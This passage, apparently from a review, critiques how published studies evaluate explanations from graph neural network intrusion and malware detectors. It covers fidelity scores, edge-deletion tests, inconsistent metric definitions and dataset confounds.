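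The test covered one 75-minute attack on one computer. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 exceeded the error threshold, and the system selected up to 25 of the most suspicious in each 15-minute window. Removing the edges GNNExplainer selected lowered the model's probability by 0.82 on average, and keeping only those edges lowered it by 0.15. These drops correspond to Fid+ and Fid-, respectively, and both look good.

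The paper does not report how many events these two averages cover, or whether "removing" an edge meant deleting it or suppressing its message. It also defines sufficiency in two opposite ways. The method section defines it as how well the selected edges alone trigger the alert, so higher is better, but the results section defines it as the fall in probability, so lower is better. The results table marks lower values as better, which supports reading 0.15 as a fall in probability.

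It is also unclear which probability fell. The error threshold was 5.016. If the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the event's actual type, events above the threshold had a probability of less than 0.7 per cent, which cannot fall by 0.82, so the figure must refer to another probability or to less surprising events. Elsewhere, Dhanuka and Rastogi describe the same measure as a fall in the anomaly score, which would make more sense for an alert.

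A separate test is easier to interpret. Dhanuka and Rastogi deleted individual edges from the input graph and ran the detector again:

| Deleted edge | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a command shell | −78% | No |
| Shell accesses a library file | −52% | No |
| Shell connects to an outside address | −41% | No |
| Login service accesses a log (low-ranked) | −3% | Yes |
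| Scheduler accesses a temporary folder (low-ranked) | −1% | Yes |

The first three falls in the score add up to 171 per cent, so the edges cannot be contributing separate shares. Each edge's contribution appears to depend on the other edges, as in the earlier example of $2ab$. The test is evidence that the top-ranked edges are necessary in this attack, but five deletions are too few to estimate how often the ranking is right.

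Dhanuka and Rastogi did not compare the explanations with random sets of edges or check whether the reduced graphs were unlike those the detector was trained on. They found that the system also explains false alarms, such as those triggered by rare but harmless maintenance. These explanations can reveal what caused the alarm, but an analyst still has to recognise that the activity is harmless.

### Malware detection from program graphs

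In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) measured sufficiency on more cases. They represented each Windows program as a control flow graph, in which a node is a block of instructions and an edge is a possible jump between blocks. A three-layer GCN classified programs as benign or malicious with 90.1 per cent accuracy. The published recall rates are consistent with a test set of 64 benign and 78 malicious programs, of which the model classified 128 correctly.

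The explanations came from integrated gradients and covered about a tenth of each graph's nodes. Higgins and colleagues tested them by structural deletion, splitting each graph into the selected edges and the rest and running the model on each part as a separate graph. Among programs the model had classified correctly, the label changed in 10.6 per cent of cases when the model received only the selected part, and in 62.1 per cent when it received only the rest. The explanations were therefore often sufficient for the label and fairly often necessary. These scores count only label changes, so they do not show whether the probabilities matched.

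*Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) used graphs from the same two collections, averaging about 9,000 nodes for benign programs and 14,000 for malicious ones. An explanation that keeps a tenth of such a graph would still contain roughly 900 to 1,400 blocks, far more than an analyst could read quickly.

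To get more detailed explanations, Higgins and colleagues took the selected part of each program, turned every instruction into a node, and trained a second GCN on the result. Keeping only the new explanation changed the label in 3.1 per cent of cases, but removing it changed the label in only 4.6 per cent. The model almost always predicted the same label from the remaining instructions, so these explanations do not identify instructions that it needs.

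Higgins and colleagues nevertheless count this low necessity in the method's favour. They combine sufficiency and necessity into one score for each level, subtract the instruction-level score from the block-level score, and treat a larger difference as better. The block-level score was 0.724 and the instruction-level score was 0.087, a difference of 0.637. If the instruction-level explanation had been worthless and scored 0, the difference would have risen to 0.724, so the measure increases as explanations get worse at the instruction level, which the method was meant to improve.

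The data are also a problem, because all the benign programs came from one collection and all the malicious ones from another. A GCN could learn to distinguish the collections by some incidental feature, such as how their programs were built, and a subgraph containing that feature would still be sufficient and necessary for the model's label. Higgins and colleagues did not test the model on programs from other sources or compare the explanations with random fragments of the same size. They acknowledge that the method may not generalise to other programs.

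Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested a different detector on 831 programs, including malware from a third collection. Their model combines several predictors, and its explanations give more weight to those that had more influence on the result. They measured Fid+ and Fid- while removing between 5 and 95 per cent of the graph, which is more informative than testing at one size, but they report the results only as curves. The version that combined the two most relevant predictors and balanced their use across programs did best.

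### Prototypes and systems in daily use

None of these studies reports results from a system in daily use. The water-treatment data came from a testbed, and both malware studies used existing collections of programs. Dhanuka and Rastogi call *PROVEX* deployable in their introduction but a research prototype in their plans for future work. Its slowest method takes three to five seconds to explain an event, its dashboard is unfinished, and no formal study has tested whether *PROVEX* helps security analysts.

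Nerini and colleagues come closest to commercial practice. Three of the five authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their software is proprietary, but the benchmark uses public and synthetic data. They advise companies deploying an explainer to check it on at least 100 examples of their own data, because pertinence may not carry over from a benchmark. They recommend thresholds for pertinence, the number of changes needed to alter a prediction, stability and speed, but none requires the selected subgraph to reproduce the model's output.
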